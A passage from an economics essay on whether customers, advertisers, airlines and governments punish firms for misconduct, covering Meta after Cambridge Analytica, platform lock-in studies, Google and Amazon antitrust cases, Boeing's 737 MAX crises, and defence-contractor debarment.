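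Potential recruits may have reacted more than users. Former recruiters told CNBC in 2019 that the share of graduates from top universities who accepted Facebook's job offers had fallen from about 85% to between 35% and 55%. Facebook said the figures were wrong. Such a drop would make sense, because a graduate with other offers can turn Facebook down without persuading friends to do the same.

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy promise. That was 23% of its 2018 profit, but only about 2.5% of the present value of its future profit, assuming annual profit stayed at the 2018 level and a discount factor of 0.9. Its shares rose slightly when the amount leaked.

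### Did users care?

Meta, which was called Facebook until 2021, regularly surveys users on whether its apps care about them and are good for the world. *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the District of Columbia in a monopoly case, reports that the Cambridge Analytica scandal caused the largest fall in user sentiment in the company's history. But when Meta studied whether sentiment affected how often people posted, commented or liked things, or how much advertising revenue it earned, it found no significant and consistent effect.

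The FTC argued that unhappy users kept using Meta's apps because they had nowhere else to go. The court concluded that the surveys mostly reflected the tone of news coverage, not the quality of the apps, and that users did have alternatives. On either view, a bad reputation cost Facebook very little use. (Meta had an interest in playing down these surveys at trial, but it had done the study in the ordinary course of business.)

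Advertisers, not users, pay Facebook. In July 2020, more than 1,000 of them, including Coca-Cola and Unilever, stopped buying ads for a month or more to protest its handling of hate speech. Facebook's revenue that quarter was still 22% higher than a year earlier.

The 100 largest advertisers brought in about 16% of Facebook's revenue, and over nine million others brought in the rest. If all 100 had stopped for a month, Facebook would have lost at most 1.3% of a year's revenue. The real loss would have been smaller because Facebook auctions its advertising space, so if Unilever doesn't bid, the next-highest bidder gets the space for a little less. The boycott was more effective as what Hirschman called voice, since Facebook agreed to an outside audit of how it keeps ads away from harmful posts.

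Meta's apps now have 3.64 billion daily users, 3% more than a year ago, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). Revenue rose 26% to $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, even though Meta had reached an $18 billion settlement with 48 states in August over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health. Meta's operating margin fell from 40% to 20% (Meta, 2026), but about three-quarters of that fall came from a $9.89 billion charge for the settlement, not from users leaving.

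The 3.64 billion figure covers Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp together, so someone who quits Facebook in disgust but moves to Instagram still counts as a user. Such switching seems to be common. In an experiment for Meta's defence, the economist John List paid people $4 for each hour they cut from their Facebook use. They were four times as likely to spend the freed time on Instagram as their earlier habits would predict, a stronger shift than to any other app.

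### Why it is hard to leave alone

Ten friends use the same social network, and each gets $5 a month of value from every other friend on it. A rival network opens that would be worth $8 a month more to each of them if the same friends were on it. Someone who moves alone gains the $8 but loses $45 of contact with the other nine, while if all ten move together, each gains the $8 and keeps that contact.

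Anyone deciding whether to move has to count who has already gone. With three friends on the new network, moving is worth 8 + 3 × 5 = $23 a month, while staying is worth 6 × 5 = $30. With four friends there, moving is worth $28 and staying $25, so the fifth person moves and the rest soon follow. The group can therefore stay for years on a network they all like less, then leave within weeks. (Many people use both at once, which makes switching easier but also means the old network keeps earning money from them.)

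*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, measured how much money it takes to get one person to leave Facebook while others stay. In the autumn of 2018, months after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the researchers asked American users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. The median answer was about $100.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) compare leaving a platform alone with leaving it together. They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, they told the students that the researchers would later draw an amount at random and offer it only to those who had said they would accept it. A student who overstated the figure would not be paid more and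 could miss an offer worth taking.

The researchers then changed what the other students would do. The table gives the platform users' average answers, as summarized by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) in *Product market traps in social media*.

| Who gives up the platform for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student, when the researchers also ask the others to leave and some presumably do | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
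| All participating students at the university | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave while others stayed, but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave. The $79 gap measures how much worse it is to be without TikTok when everyone else has it than when nobody does. For Instagram, the gap is $53. Students who didn't use the platforms were even keener to remove them, and 83% of those not on TikTok would have paid to remove it.

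Bursztyn and colleagues call it a product market trap when people feel pressure to use a product they would prefer did not exist. Of the Instagram users who wanted the app gone, 76% gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. Only 5% of students wanted to live in a world without Maps, which the study used as a comparison.

These averages hide a lot of disagreement. Only 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform, so most of them would rather have kept it. The results for TikTok are also less consistent than they look. When the researchers asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, although 60% had been willing to pay for everyone to leave. The students were also young, and a month is a short time in which to find other ways of keeping in touch. (Some of the researchers have since founded a company that helps groups take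 breaks from social media together.)

Friends may matter less to a platform's value than the experiment first suggests. The values in the second row of the table, where some of the other students leave, are lower than those in the first by 29% for TikTok and 21% for Instagram. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025), a much larger study of American users of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X, attributes 20–34% of those platforms' value to users' connections with each other. The rest comes from things like entertainment, which another app could provide.

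The experiment shows why Meta could find so little connection between people's opinions of its apps and how much they used them. A student who would pay to be rid of Instagram may spend as much time on it as one who loves it. The experiment didn't involve misconduct, however.

### Invest first, harvest later

A firm whose users can't easily leave might also deliberately let its product get worse. The writer Cory Doctorow coined the word "enshittification" for this in 2022. In Doctorow's account, a platform first treats its users well, often at a loss, until they depend on it. It then treats them worse to attract businesses, such as advertisers and sellers. Once the businesses depend on the platform too, the owner takes as much as it can from both groups, until so little value is left that the platform dies.

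Economists had already described a simpler version. In *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987), Paul Klemperer considered firms that sell to the same customers twice. Suppose a product costs c to supply and switching costs a customer s. A firm can charge existing customers up to s more than a rival would, so the second price is c + s. Since each customer is worth having for that reason, firms compete to attract them with low initial prices. If competition for new customers is perfect, the first price is

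c − δs.

If c is $10, s is $6 and δ is 0.9, a new customer pays $4.60 and an old one $16. The firm loses $5.40 on each new customer and later earns $6, which is worth $5.40 when discounted to the start. It makes no profit overall, and a customer who expected the later price would be no worse off than if both prices had been $10. High prices for old customers therefore don't prove that customers have lost out. But people who joined Facebook in 2008 could hardly have known how much privacy they would be giving up ten years later.

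New customers can protect old ones if the firm has to treat both groups the same. Suppose the firm has 100 locked-in customers who will pay $16, while new customers will join only if the price is $11 or less. Charging $16 earns a profit of $600 from the old customers. Charging $11 earns a profit of $1 from every customer, plus $5.40 in future profit from each new one. The lower price is more profitable only if at least 79 new customers join. A fast-growing platform therefore has a reason to treat everyone well, but it loses that reason as it runs out of people to recruit.

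Growth protects captive users only if the platform can't tell them apart from other users, and Meta can. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Meta adjusts the number of ads for each user and shows more to people it predicts will cut their use the least. So the users least able to leave tend to get the most ads.

Meta also tends to launch a feature first and add most of the ads later. Stories, posts that disappear after a day, began with almost no ads. On Facebook's mobile feed, the share of posts that were ads tripled between 2014 and 2022. One executive wrote that Meta had to "provide consumers the formats they want first and monetize second". This is close to the pattern in Klemperer's model, but any firm launching a free product might do the same, so the pattern doesn't show that users were locked in.

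### Can a dominant platform get worse without losing money?

A 2020 Google study found that the company could make its search results worse without losing revenue, according to *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block. A court in Washington relied on the study when it ruled in August 2024 that Google had a monopoly in general internet search. Google also admitted that it changed its product without worrying that users might go elsewhere.

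The honesty condition's φ was close to zero for a fall in quality. But the study shows only what Google could have done. People don't leave friends behind when they switch search engines, so something other than network effects must have kept users on Google.

Users seem to stay with a dominant platform partly because they don't know the alternatives. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Allcott and colleagues paid Google users to try Microsoft's Bing for two weeks, and a third of them then chose to keep it. Simply making people choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points. Most people stay with Google without knowing how good its rivals are, so they may not notice if Google falls behind.

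In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Janek Bevendorff and colleagues tracked thousands of searches for product reviews and found that Google, Bing and the smaller DuckDuckGo all had trouble with low-quality pages written to earn sales commissions. Bing and DuckDuckGo hardly have captive users, so lock-in can't be the whole cause of bad search results.

Amazon's search results come closer to Doctorow's description. Invision reports that the FTC and 17 states sued the company in 2023, alleging among other things that it had replaced ordinary search results with paid ones and favoured its own products. The complaint also alleged that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, had told executives to accept more irrelevant ads because they were profitable. Amazon denies breaking the law. The trial will start on 29 March 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*. No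 court has yet decided whether shoppers got a worse service or whether they could have gone elsewhere.

A second lawsuit, filed in 2026, concerns the businesses that pay for those ads. Amazon had told them for years that it ran second-price auctions, in which the winner pays one cent more than the next-highest bid. If one seller bids $2 and another bids $1.20, the first should pay $1.21. The FTC alleges that Amazon added undisclosed surcharges and that the advertisers included more than 500,000 small and medium-sized businesses. Amazon replies that no advertiser ever pays more than its bid and that the FTC has relied on a few simplified messages.

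Retail Dive reports that, according to the complaint, the practice went on for over seven years and Amazon believed that disclosing it could do "irrevocable damage to advertiser trust". If the allegation is true, fear of a bad reputation led Amazon to keep the practice secret instead of stopping it.

### What the Meta ruling found

In November 2025 the court rejected the FTC's claim that Meta held a monopoly. The FTC had argued that Meta's apps had deteriorated, with more ads and fewer posts from friends. The court found that the apps had improved, citing new features and more relevant ads. It said friends' posts had become scarcer mainly because people were posting less.

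Much of this finding relied on users' behavior. When Meta withheld ads from a small group of Facebook users, they spent only 7% more time on the app. When Meta gave most Instagram users Reels, its short videos, they spent almost 50% more time on Instagram than users without Reels. The court concluded that people barely minded the ads and liked the videos.

But time spent is a poor guide to what captive users want. Someone who hates ads but can't leave may spend as much time on Facebook as someone who doesn't mind them, and the students who wanted Instagram gone used it anyway. The court had better evidence from Europe, where regulators made Meta offer versions without ads for €5.99–7.99 a month. Users there could avoid the ads and stay connected to their friends, yet fewer than one in 10,000 paid. Some may have objected to paying for something that had always been free, but if many people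 found the ads unbearable, more of them would probably have subscribed.

The court in Meta's monopoly trial left open the possibility that Meta's apps, though better than before, are still worse than they would be with more competition. *Meta wins monopoly trial, convinces judge that social networking is dead* therefore goes further than the ruling when it suggests that Meta successfully argued that enshittification isn't real.

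The court's findings on competition are harder to dispute. When TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018, young adults cut their time on Facebook by a quarter. By 2021 Meta estimated that Facebook users who had downloaded TikTok were using Facebook 17–26% less as a result. Meta responded by adding Reels, even though it earned less from them at first. By 2025 Meta's apps accounted for about 30% of the time Americans spent on the six apps that the court counted as one market. Without YouTube, whose inclusion the court thought more debatable, the share was 54%.

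Friends are also a weaker reason to stay on a platform than they once were. Americans now spend only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at friends' posts. Someone who mostly watches strangers' videos can do so on another app even if their friends don't switch.

So users can punish Meta for being dull, but that doesn't show they can punish it for misusing their data, because they notice a boring feed at once but can't see where their data goes. TikTok's success gave Meta a reason to show better videos, but the evidence the court discussed on competition hardly concerns privacy. The ruling also covers Meta's position in 2025, not 2018. The court said that apps for keeping up with friends may have been a separate market when the FTC sued in 2020, but the FTC had to show that Meta still held a monopoly. Bloomberg's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta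 Win in Monopoly Case* (2026) reported in January that the FTC would appeal, and by May the agency had asked the appeals court to revive the case, according to Shopifreaks.

### Platforms that people did leave

Network effects didn't keep users on MySpace, which was the largest social network in the United States until Facebook overtook it in 2009. News Corporation bought it for $580 million in 2005 and sold it for a reported $35 million in 2011. MySpace had signed a $900 million advertising deal with Google that depended on traffic, and its pages became cluttered with ads. This looks like harvesting, and users left. But many Americans hadn't yet joined any social network, so Facebook could grow by signing up newcomers as well as by attracting MySpace users. A challenger to Facebook today would find few people who aren't already on a social network.

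Twitter's advertisers left faster than its users. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, dismissed most of the staff and loosened its rules on what people could post. Musk said advertising revenue had fallen by about half by July 2023. Twitter had depended on large brands, which could reach the same people elsewhere and didn't want their names next to offensive posts. Facebook's millions of small advertisers had more to lose by leaving, because many relied on its targeting to find customers.

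Many users stayed with Twitter, now called X, but others moved to Bluesky or to Threads, which had 400 million monthly users by August 2025. People could join Threads with an Instagram account and follow the same people there, so they didn't have to rebuild their contacts. Because of this existing network, Meta, which owns both apps, gained from users' anger at X, even though users had tried to punish Meta itself in 2018.

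### Taking data and friends elsewhere

Data portability laws are meant to make leaving a platform easier. Since May 2018, EU law has given people the right to a copy of the personal data they have provided to a company, in a form that another service can read. A user can therefore leave Facebook without losing ten years of photos, but the right does little for someone whose friends are all still there.

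Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required the largest platforms to give users continuous access to their data. It also requires Meta to let other messaging services connect to WhatsApp if they ask, so that people can leave WhatsApp and still write to friends who use it. Meta opened the first connections in Europe in November 2025, to two small apps, BirdyChat and Haiket, but WhatsApp users must turn the option on to receive messages from them. The law doesn't require social networks such as Facebook and Instagram to connect to rivals in this way.

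The ACCESS Act, a US bill that would require this, was still in a Senate committee when Bursztyn and colleagues wrote about it in June 2026, and earlier versions had failed. Utah passed its own law in 2025, due to take effect in July 2026. The FTC had also sued under existing law, alleging that Facebook had denied makers of competing apps access to its systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025) explains that the court threw out this claim because Facebook had lifted the restrictions in 2018, and the FTC could act only against current or imminent violations.

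Any rule that lets people take their friends' details with them also has a privacy problem. Kogan's quiz collected data on millions of people because their friends had agreed to share it. A rival network that imports a user's contacts needs some of the same information, and the friends may not want the new network to have it.

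## What can airlines do when only two companies make large jets?

Airlines ought to be better at punishing a supplier than Facebook's users are. They employ engineers and lawyers, they buy the same kind of product for decades, and one order can be worth billions of dollars. Two crashes of a new Boeing aircraft, the 737 MAX, killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019 and gave airlines a strong reason to leave. But Boeing and Airbus form a duopoly, a market with two sellers, and Airbus had already sold most of the jets it could build for years. (China's Comac has about 1,000 orders for a rival to the 737, mostly from Chinese airlines.)

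### What Boeing left out of the manual

Boeing developed the 737 MAX in response to competition from Airbus. Airbus had launched a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and Southwest Airlines, which flies only 737s, threatened to switch. In 2011 Boeing decided to put larger engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The new engines tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow.

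Airlines wanted a jet that their 737 pilots could fly with little new training, and Boeing had promised Southwest $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to work at low speeds. Two Boeing employees hid the change from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group that decides what training pilots need. As a result, the manuals and training material for US airlines contained nothing about MCAS.

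Soon after takeoff on 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off Boeing's MCAS software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and 189 people died. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, killing 157. *Grounded Max jets could contribute to higher summer fares* (Koenig, 2019) reports that the software forced the planes' noses down and the pilots could not regain control. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, attributes the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). Fortune (2020) reports that an international review also blamed regulators who were poorly prepared to assess the design.

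The airlines were expert buyers, but Boeing had kept information about the MAX from them. Regulators around the world grounded the plane within days of the second crash, and the FAA kept it out of service for 20 months.

A second scandal came in January 2024, when a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of a nearly new MAX 9 flown by Alaska Airlines. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for repairs and put it back without its four bolts. Nobody died, but this time the fault lay in how Boeing built its aircraft, which gave every customer reason to worry.

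### Why airlines stayed

At the end of 2018, Airbus had 7,577 unfilled orders and had delivered 800 jets that year. At that rate, a new customer at the back of the queue would wait over nine years. Boeing's customers were waiting for about 4,700 MAXs. If they had all moved to Airbus, building the extra jets would have taken another seven and a half years at the rate Airbus was making the A320 family. An airline can sometimes get an earlier place by leasing, or when another customer drops out, but there aren't thousands of such places.

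In Rob and Sekiguchi's model, competition between two sellers is enough to discipline them because disappointed customers can switch immediately. But when both jet makers have full order books, an airline that switches mostly gives up its place in one queue for a later place in the other.

Airlines also have switching costs. A pilot qualified on the 737 needs a separate qualification to fly the A320, and mechanics need new training, tools and spare parts. Southwest had 9,700 pilots (Zhang 2020, *A Statistical Analysis of the Potential Impact of Boeing 737 MAX Crashes*). If each spent a month retraining, the airline would lose about 800 pilot-years of flying.

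Contracts also discourage airlines from switching manufacturers. An airline pays a deposit and then instalments before delivery, and it normally forfeits money if it cancels without cause. It can usually cancel without penalty only once a jet is more than a year late. Boeing also paid part of its compensation for the 737 MAX grounding as discounts on later aircraft, which an airline can use only if it keeps buying from Boeing.

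Finally, airlines want Boeing to survive as a competitor to Airbus. In June 2019, three months after the second crash and with the MAX still grounded, British Airways' owner IAG signed a letter of intent to buy 200 of them. Its short-haul fleets were mostly Airbus. If a second bidder lowers the price of 200 jets from $50 million each by just 5%, the buyer saves $500 million. (Each airline would still rather have other airlines keep Boeing alive, so Boeing presumably had to offer IAG a very good price.)

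### Orders lost to anger, delay and the pandemic

The table covers all commercial jets each company makes. Orders are net of cancellations, and the 2026 figures run through October.

| Year | Boeing orders | Boeing deliveries | Boeing backlog | Airbus orders | Airbus deliveries | Airbus backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 912 | 763 | 5,856 | 1,109 | 718 | 7,260 |
| 2018 | 893 | 806 | 5,951 | 747 | 800 | 7,577 |
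| 2019 | −87 | 380 | 5,625 | 768 | 863 | 7,482 |
| 2020 | −1,026 | 157 | 4,223 | 268 | 566 | 7,184 |
| 2021 | 479 | 340 | 4,250 | 507 | 611 | 7,082 |
| 2022 | 774 | 480 | 4,578 | 820 | 661 | 7,239 |
| 2023 | 1,314 | 528 | 5,626 | 2,094 | 735 | 8,598 |
| 2024 | 317 | 348 | 5,595 | 826 | 766 | 8,658 |
| 2025 | 1,173 | 600 | 6,130 | 889 | 793 | 8,754 |
| 2026 | 783 | 524 | 6,457 | 1,305 | 621 | 9,436 |

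Boeing's order figures aren't quite consistent from year to year because it stops counting orders it considers doubtful, even if nobody has cancelled them, and hasn't always reported these adjustments the same way. For 2025, The National (2026) gives 1,173 net orders with the adjustments, while AIAA's *Boeing Delivers 600 Jets in 2025, Marking Strongest Year Since 2018* (2026) gives 1,075 without them.

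The best evidence of how anger at Boeing affected orders comes from 2019, before the pandemic. Airlines cancelled 183 MAX orders that year, about 4% of those outstanding, and placed only 47 new ones. The Saudi airline flyadeal dropped a provisional order for 30 and chose Airbus. Indonesia's Garuda asked to cancel 49 because its passengers had lost trust in the aircraft, but Boeing still listed them as undelivered orders in September 2026. Ethiopian Airlines, which had lost a MAX and everyone on board, ordered more in 2023.

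In 2020 airlines cancelled another 641 MAX orders. The pandemic had wiped out most air travel, but that can't fully explain the cancellations, because Airbus's customers cancelled only 115 orders, or 1.5% of its backlog. At that rate, Boeing would have lost about 70 MAX orders. The other 570 or so could reflect either distrust or delay. Many MAXs became a year late in 2020, which let Boeing's customers cancel without penalty just when they had no use for new jets. Airbus's customers mostly didn't have that option.

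These customers' later orders suggest that delay mattered more than distrust. The leasing company Avolon cancelled 75 MAXs in April 2020, along with four Airbus jets. *Boeing jet deliveries drop 14% in October* (Catchpole, 2026) reports that Avolon ordered 140 MAXs in October 2026, giving Boeing its best October for net orders since 1997. Norwegian Air cancelled 92 MAXs in 2020 and sued Boeing, then ordered 50 in 2022. Across all customers, Boeing received 749 new MAX orders and 374 cancellations in 2021. It may have needed large discounts to win the new orders, which would be a penalty that order counts don't show.

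Orders in 2024, the year of the door-panel failure, are harder to interpret. Boeing's net orders fell by 76%, but Airbus's fell by 61% after an exceptional 2023. United Airlines said it would plan without the MAX 10, the largest 737 MAX, and arranged to lease 35 Airbus jets. Its complaint was again about delay. The FAA did not approve the MAX 10 until 20 October 2026 (OPB, *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max*, 2026).

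Boeing won more orders than Airbus in 2025, but that doesn't prove it had regained airlines' trust, because politics may have influenced some of the orders. Governments own or influence many airlines, and Qatar Airways placed one of the year's largest orders during a visit by President Trump.

### Passengers worried, but they kept flying

Airlines would have had more reason to leave Boeing if passengers had refused to board the MAX. In a Barclays survey of 1,765 fliers, reported by HeraldNet, 44% said they would wait at least a year after the aircraft's return before flying on it, and only 20% said they would fly on it immediately.

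Zhang tested whether people's bookings matched such answers. In early 2020, American Airlines and Air Canada were already selling seats on MAX flights planned for later that year. Zhang counted the occupied seats on the airlines' seat maps for two routes and compared dates before and after the MAX was due to return. Zhang found no statistically significant sign that passengers were avoiding it. This evidence is weak because few people were booking autumn trips during the pandemic, and some passengers don't choose a seat until later. Some may also not have known which plane they were booking. Zhang cites a survey in which about half of respondents had not heard of the MAX or didn't know about the grounding.

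Gol, a Brazilian airline, was the first to return the MAX to service. It filled 81% of its seats that month, one percentage point less than a year earlier, according to The Independent. The figure includes Gol's older 737s, and the airline had cut its flights by about a third, which would have made the remaining ones easier to fill.

Studies of an earlier jet, the DC-10, suggest that passengers avoid an aircraft after a crash, but not for long. Six to nine months after a 1979 crash that killed 273 people, airlines flying the DC-10 had about the same market share as before the crash. After another DC-10 crash in 1989, bookings on the jet dropped substantially but recovered within six months. The MAX's 20-month grounding may therefore have outlasted most people's reluctance to fly on it.

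The MAX 9 was out of service for only a few weeks after the 2024 failure. CNN reports that use of the travel site Kayak's filter for excluding MAX flights rose 15-fold. This shows that some passengers cared, but a 15-fold rise from a very low level could still involve few people.

### Was Boeing's loss a loss of reputation?

Boeing lost about $36 billion from 2019 to 2024. In 2019 alone, it set aside $8.3 billion to compensate airlines for the grounding. It reported another $6 billion loss for the first nine months of 2025, though selling its flight-navigation business made the full year profitable. For the same months of 2026, it reported a $551 million loss. Its share of the two companies' net orders fell from 49% in 2017–2018 to 32% in 2019–2025.

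Most of the financial damage came from jets that Boeing could not deliver rather than jets that airlines refused to buy. From 2019 to 2025, Airbus delivered 11% fewer jets than it would have at its 2018 rate, largely because of the pandemic and parts shortages. If Boeing's deliveries had fallen by the same percentage, it would have delivered about 2,200 more jets. The grounding stopped deliveries of the MAX, and production faults later held up both the MAX and the larger 787. A seven-week strike cut output in 2024, and most of Boeing's 2025 loss came from a charge for delays to another jet, the 777X.

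Boeing owed airlines compensation for late aircraft whether or not anyone thought worse of the company, so the compensation is a liability rather than a reputational loss. The fall in Boeing's share of orders looks most like lost reputation, but airlines also had practical reasons to choose Airbus, such as the MAX 10 not yet being available. *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026) quotes Stephanie Pope, the head of Boeing's commercial business, as saying "Demand is not our issue." Boeing's backlog, including its military work, was then growing toward a record $745 billion.

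A long queue also delays the fall in profit from losing orders. Since the start of 2023, Boeing has won 41% of the two companies' net orders, about a sixth less than its earlier share. Suppose its share never recovers, profit is proportional to orders, and distrust is the only cause of the decline. If the lost orders would have gone to the back of a ten-year queue, Boeing's profit doesn't fall until the eleventh year. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, profit from then on makes up only δ¹⁰, or 35%, of the present value of all its future profit. The leaving share (φ) is therefore about 0.06 instead of 0.16. Discounts and lost deposits would reduce profit sooner, but few chief executives stay long enough to see the later losses.

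Boeing's board dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019. In March 2024 the heads of several American airlines asked to meet Boeing's directors without his successor, David Calhoun, who announced days later that he would step down. The airlines couldn't easily switch to another supplier, so they used what Hirschman called voice, which means complaining to a company instead of leaving it. This seems to have worked better than cancelling orders.

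The concealment was also a terrible financial decision for Boeing, even if φ was close to zero. A $1 million discount on each of the 724 MAXs that Southwest has ordered would have cost less than a tenth of the compensation that Boeing set aside in 2019. Simulator training would also have made the MAX harder to sell to other airlines, but that is unlikely to have cost Boeing as much as two crashes. Like Enron's managers, the people responsible either miscalculated or did not expect to bear the cost themselves.

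### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA, but agreed to defer prosecution for three years if Boeing paid $2.5 billion and improved its compliance. About $1.77 billion of this was compensation for airlines, $500 million was for the victims' families, and only $244 million was a criminal penalty. A jury later acquitted the only person prosecutors charged, a former Boeing pilot.

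The door panel blew out two days before the three-year term of Boeing's agreement with the Justice Department ended. In May 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud, according to the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December, objecting to how the department would choose an independent monitor and to the court's minor role in supervising Boeing.

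In May 2025 the department, under a new administration, agreed not to prosecute Boeing. According to the Associated Press (2025), Boeing promised to pay or invest $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the families and safety measures, and could choose its own compliance consultant. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that O'Connor dismissed the charge that November because he believed he had no authority to refuse, but he complained that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability".

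Some of the families appealed and lost on 31 March 2026. The Fifth Circuit held that Boeing's breach had ended the 2021 agreement, so the families could no longer challenge it. It also held that prosecutors had consulted them adequately about the 2025 agreement, and that it had no power to review whether dropping the case was in the public interest. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), the families' lawyer points out that the same court had rejected their challenge in 2023 as premature. In April, the families asked the full court to review the decision (Chiem, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*, 2026). Boeing paid about $700 million under the settlement in the third quarter of 2026.

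### The regulator's production limit

The FAA's penalties directly affected Boeing's output. After the door-panel failure, the agency limited MAX production to 38 a month. It had already taken away Boeing's authority to certify individual planes as fit to fly, for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. Shepardson (2026), in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*, reports that the FAA raised the production limit to 42 in 2025, backed an increase to 47 in May 2026, and fully restored Boeing's certification authority that July.

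A binding production limit costs Boeing money immediately, whereas a lost order may cost it little for a decade. But the 38-a-month limit had little effect at first, because Boeing's 737 deliveries averaged only 22 a month in 2024. It mattered more in 2025, when they averaged 37. The limit also made airlines wait longer for their jets, and such shortages can raise fares. During the first grounding, Southwest raised average fares by 1.7%, or about $4, on routes where it had flown the MAX, according to *Capacity Disruptions and Pricing* (Divakaruni and Navarro Sarmiento, 2024).

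By late 2026, Boeing's own factories were the tighter constraint. Boeing delivered 32 MAXs in October, and Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* attributes the slow progress towards 47 a month to a shortage of wings. Boeing expects to miss its target of 500 MAX deliveries for the year and plans to cut its commercial workforce by about 5%, according to KIRO 7's *Boeing’s 737 MAX deliveries fall to lowest monthly total since November 2025* (2026).

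## Do governments stop buying from contractors that defraud them?

The US government rarely bars its largest suppliers from new federal contracts, even when they have admitted to cheating it. Such a ban can cover every federal agency, and it could ruin a weapons maker, which has few other customers and needs the government's permission to sell abroad.

### Suspension and debarment

*Fraud in the DoD* (McLaughlin and Rowe, 2019), written by two Air Force fraud investigators, describes two kinds of ban. Suspension usually lasts up to a year and requires only "adequate evidence" of misconduct, so an agency can suspend a contractor during an investigation. Debarment generally lasts up to three years and often follows a criminal conviction.

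An agency official decides whether to ban a contractor under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's purchasing rules. A ban is meant to protect the government, not to punish the firm, so the official has to judge the firm's "present responsibility", meaning whether the government can trust it now. A firm that has dismissed the culprits, repaid the money and tightened its controls can argue that it is responsible today, however serious the fraud was. Even if the official bans the firm, an agency can still buy from it for a compelling reason.

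Agencies can waive a contractor's suspension or debarment for a compelling reason, such as the contractor being the only maker of a missile. McLaughlin and Rowe think suspension and debarment aren't real options for the 100 largest defence contractors, and that waivers make them half measures even when agencies use them.

Some bans have cost large contractors very little. In 1989 the government debarred Boeing's Washington office for mishandling Pentagon planning documents, but that office didn't sell the government anything. In 1985 the government gave General Dynamics new contracts worth $892.2 million on the day it lifted the company's suspension. In 2015 L-3 Communications admitted it had known for years that gun sights it sold to the military could fail in cold or humid weather. It paid $25.6 million, but the government neither suspended nor debarred it, according to the Project on Government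 Oversight's *Drawing a Bead on Contractor Misconduct*.

From 2013 to 2017 the Defense Department signed more than $334 billion in contracts with firms that had been indicted, fined or convicted for fraud, or had settled a fraud case. The figure comes from a report to Congress that FAS's *Defense Contracting Fraud* summarises. One settlement over a small contract could bring all of a conglomerate's other contracts into the total, so the figure doesn't measure the size of the frauds.

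### What accused contractors lose

Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk (1999), in *Defense Procurement Fraud, Penalties, and Contractor Influence*, tested whether large contractors are penalized less for fraud. They studied 249 alleged frauds by 98 contractors between 1983 and 1995, using 396 news reports of allegations, indictments, suspensions and fines. According to McLaughlin and Rowe, shares in contractors outside the top 100 fell significantly when the news came out, while shares in the top 100 did not. The gap remained after Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk controlled for differences in firms and types of fraud. The smaller contractors also lost government revenue afterwards, and the top 100 generally didn't, so investors seem to have judged that risk correctly.

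More recent evidence suggests that agencies do buy less from a firm that has defrauded them, but only once it has settled. *Fraud Allegations and Government Contracting* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) studied 296 lawsuits that whistleblowers filed between 2000 and 2012. Under the False Claims Act, someone who knows that a contractor is cheating the government can sue on its behalf and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. The accusation is usually new to the agency, and the government publishes details of its contracts, so the researchers could see how the agency's buying changed.

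After a contractor was accused of fraud, agencies bought as much from it as before. But they replaced about 14% of their cost-plus contracts with fixed-price ones, mainly when buying services. Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays whatever costs the contractor reports, plus a profit, so a contractor that pads its costs by $1 million receives at least $1 million more. Under a fixed-price contract, it would receive nothing extra. If the contractor eventually settled, agencies cut their purchases from it by about 15%.

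Agencies may be sensible to wait, since the government declines to pursue most of these cases. A 15% cut is also a real penalty. If the cut were permanent, the firm sold only to that agency, and its profit fell in proportion to sales, the leaving share (φ) would be 0.15, far more than Equifax or a typical scandal-hit bank seems to have lost. For a firm that earned a tenth of its profit from the agency, φ would be 0.015. The 15% is an average, so agencies could be making large cuts to firms that have rivals and none to sole suppliers.

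### Influence or irreplaceability?

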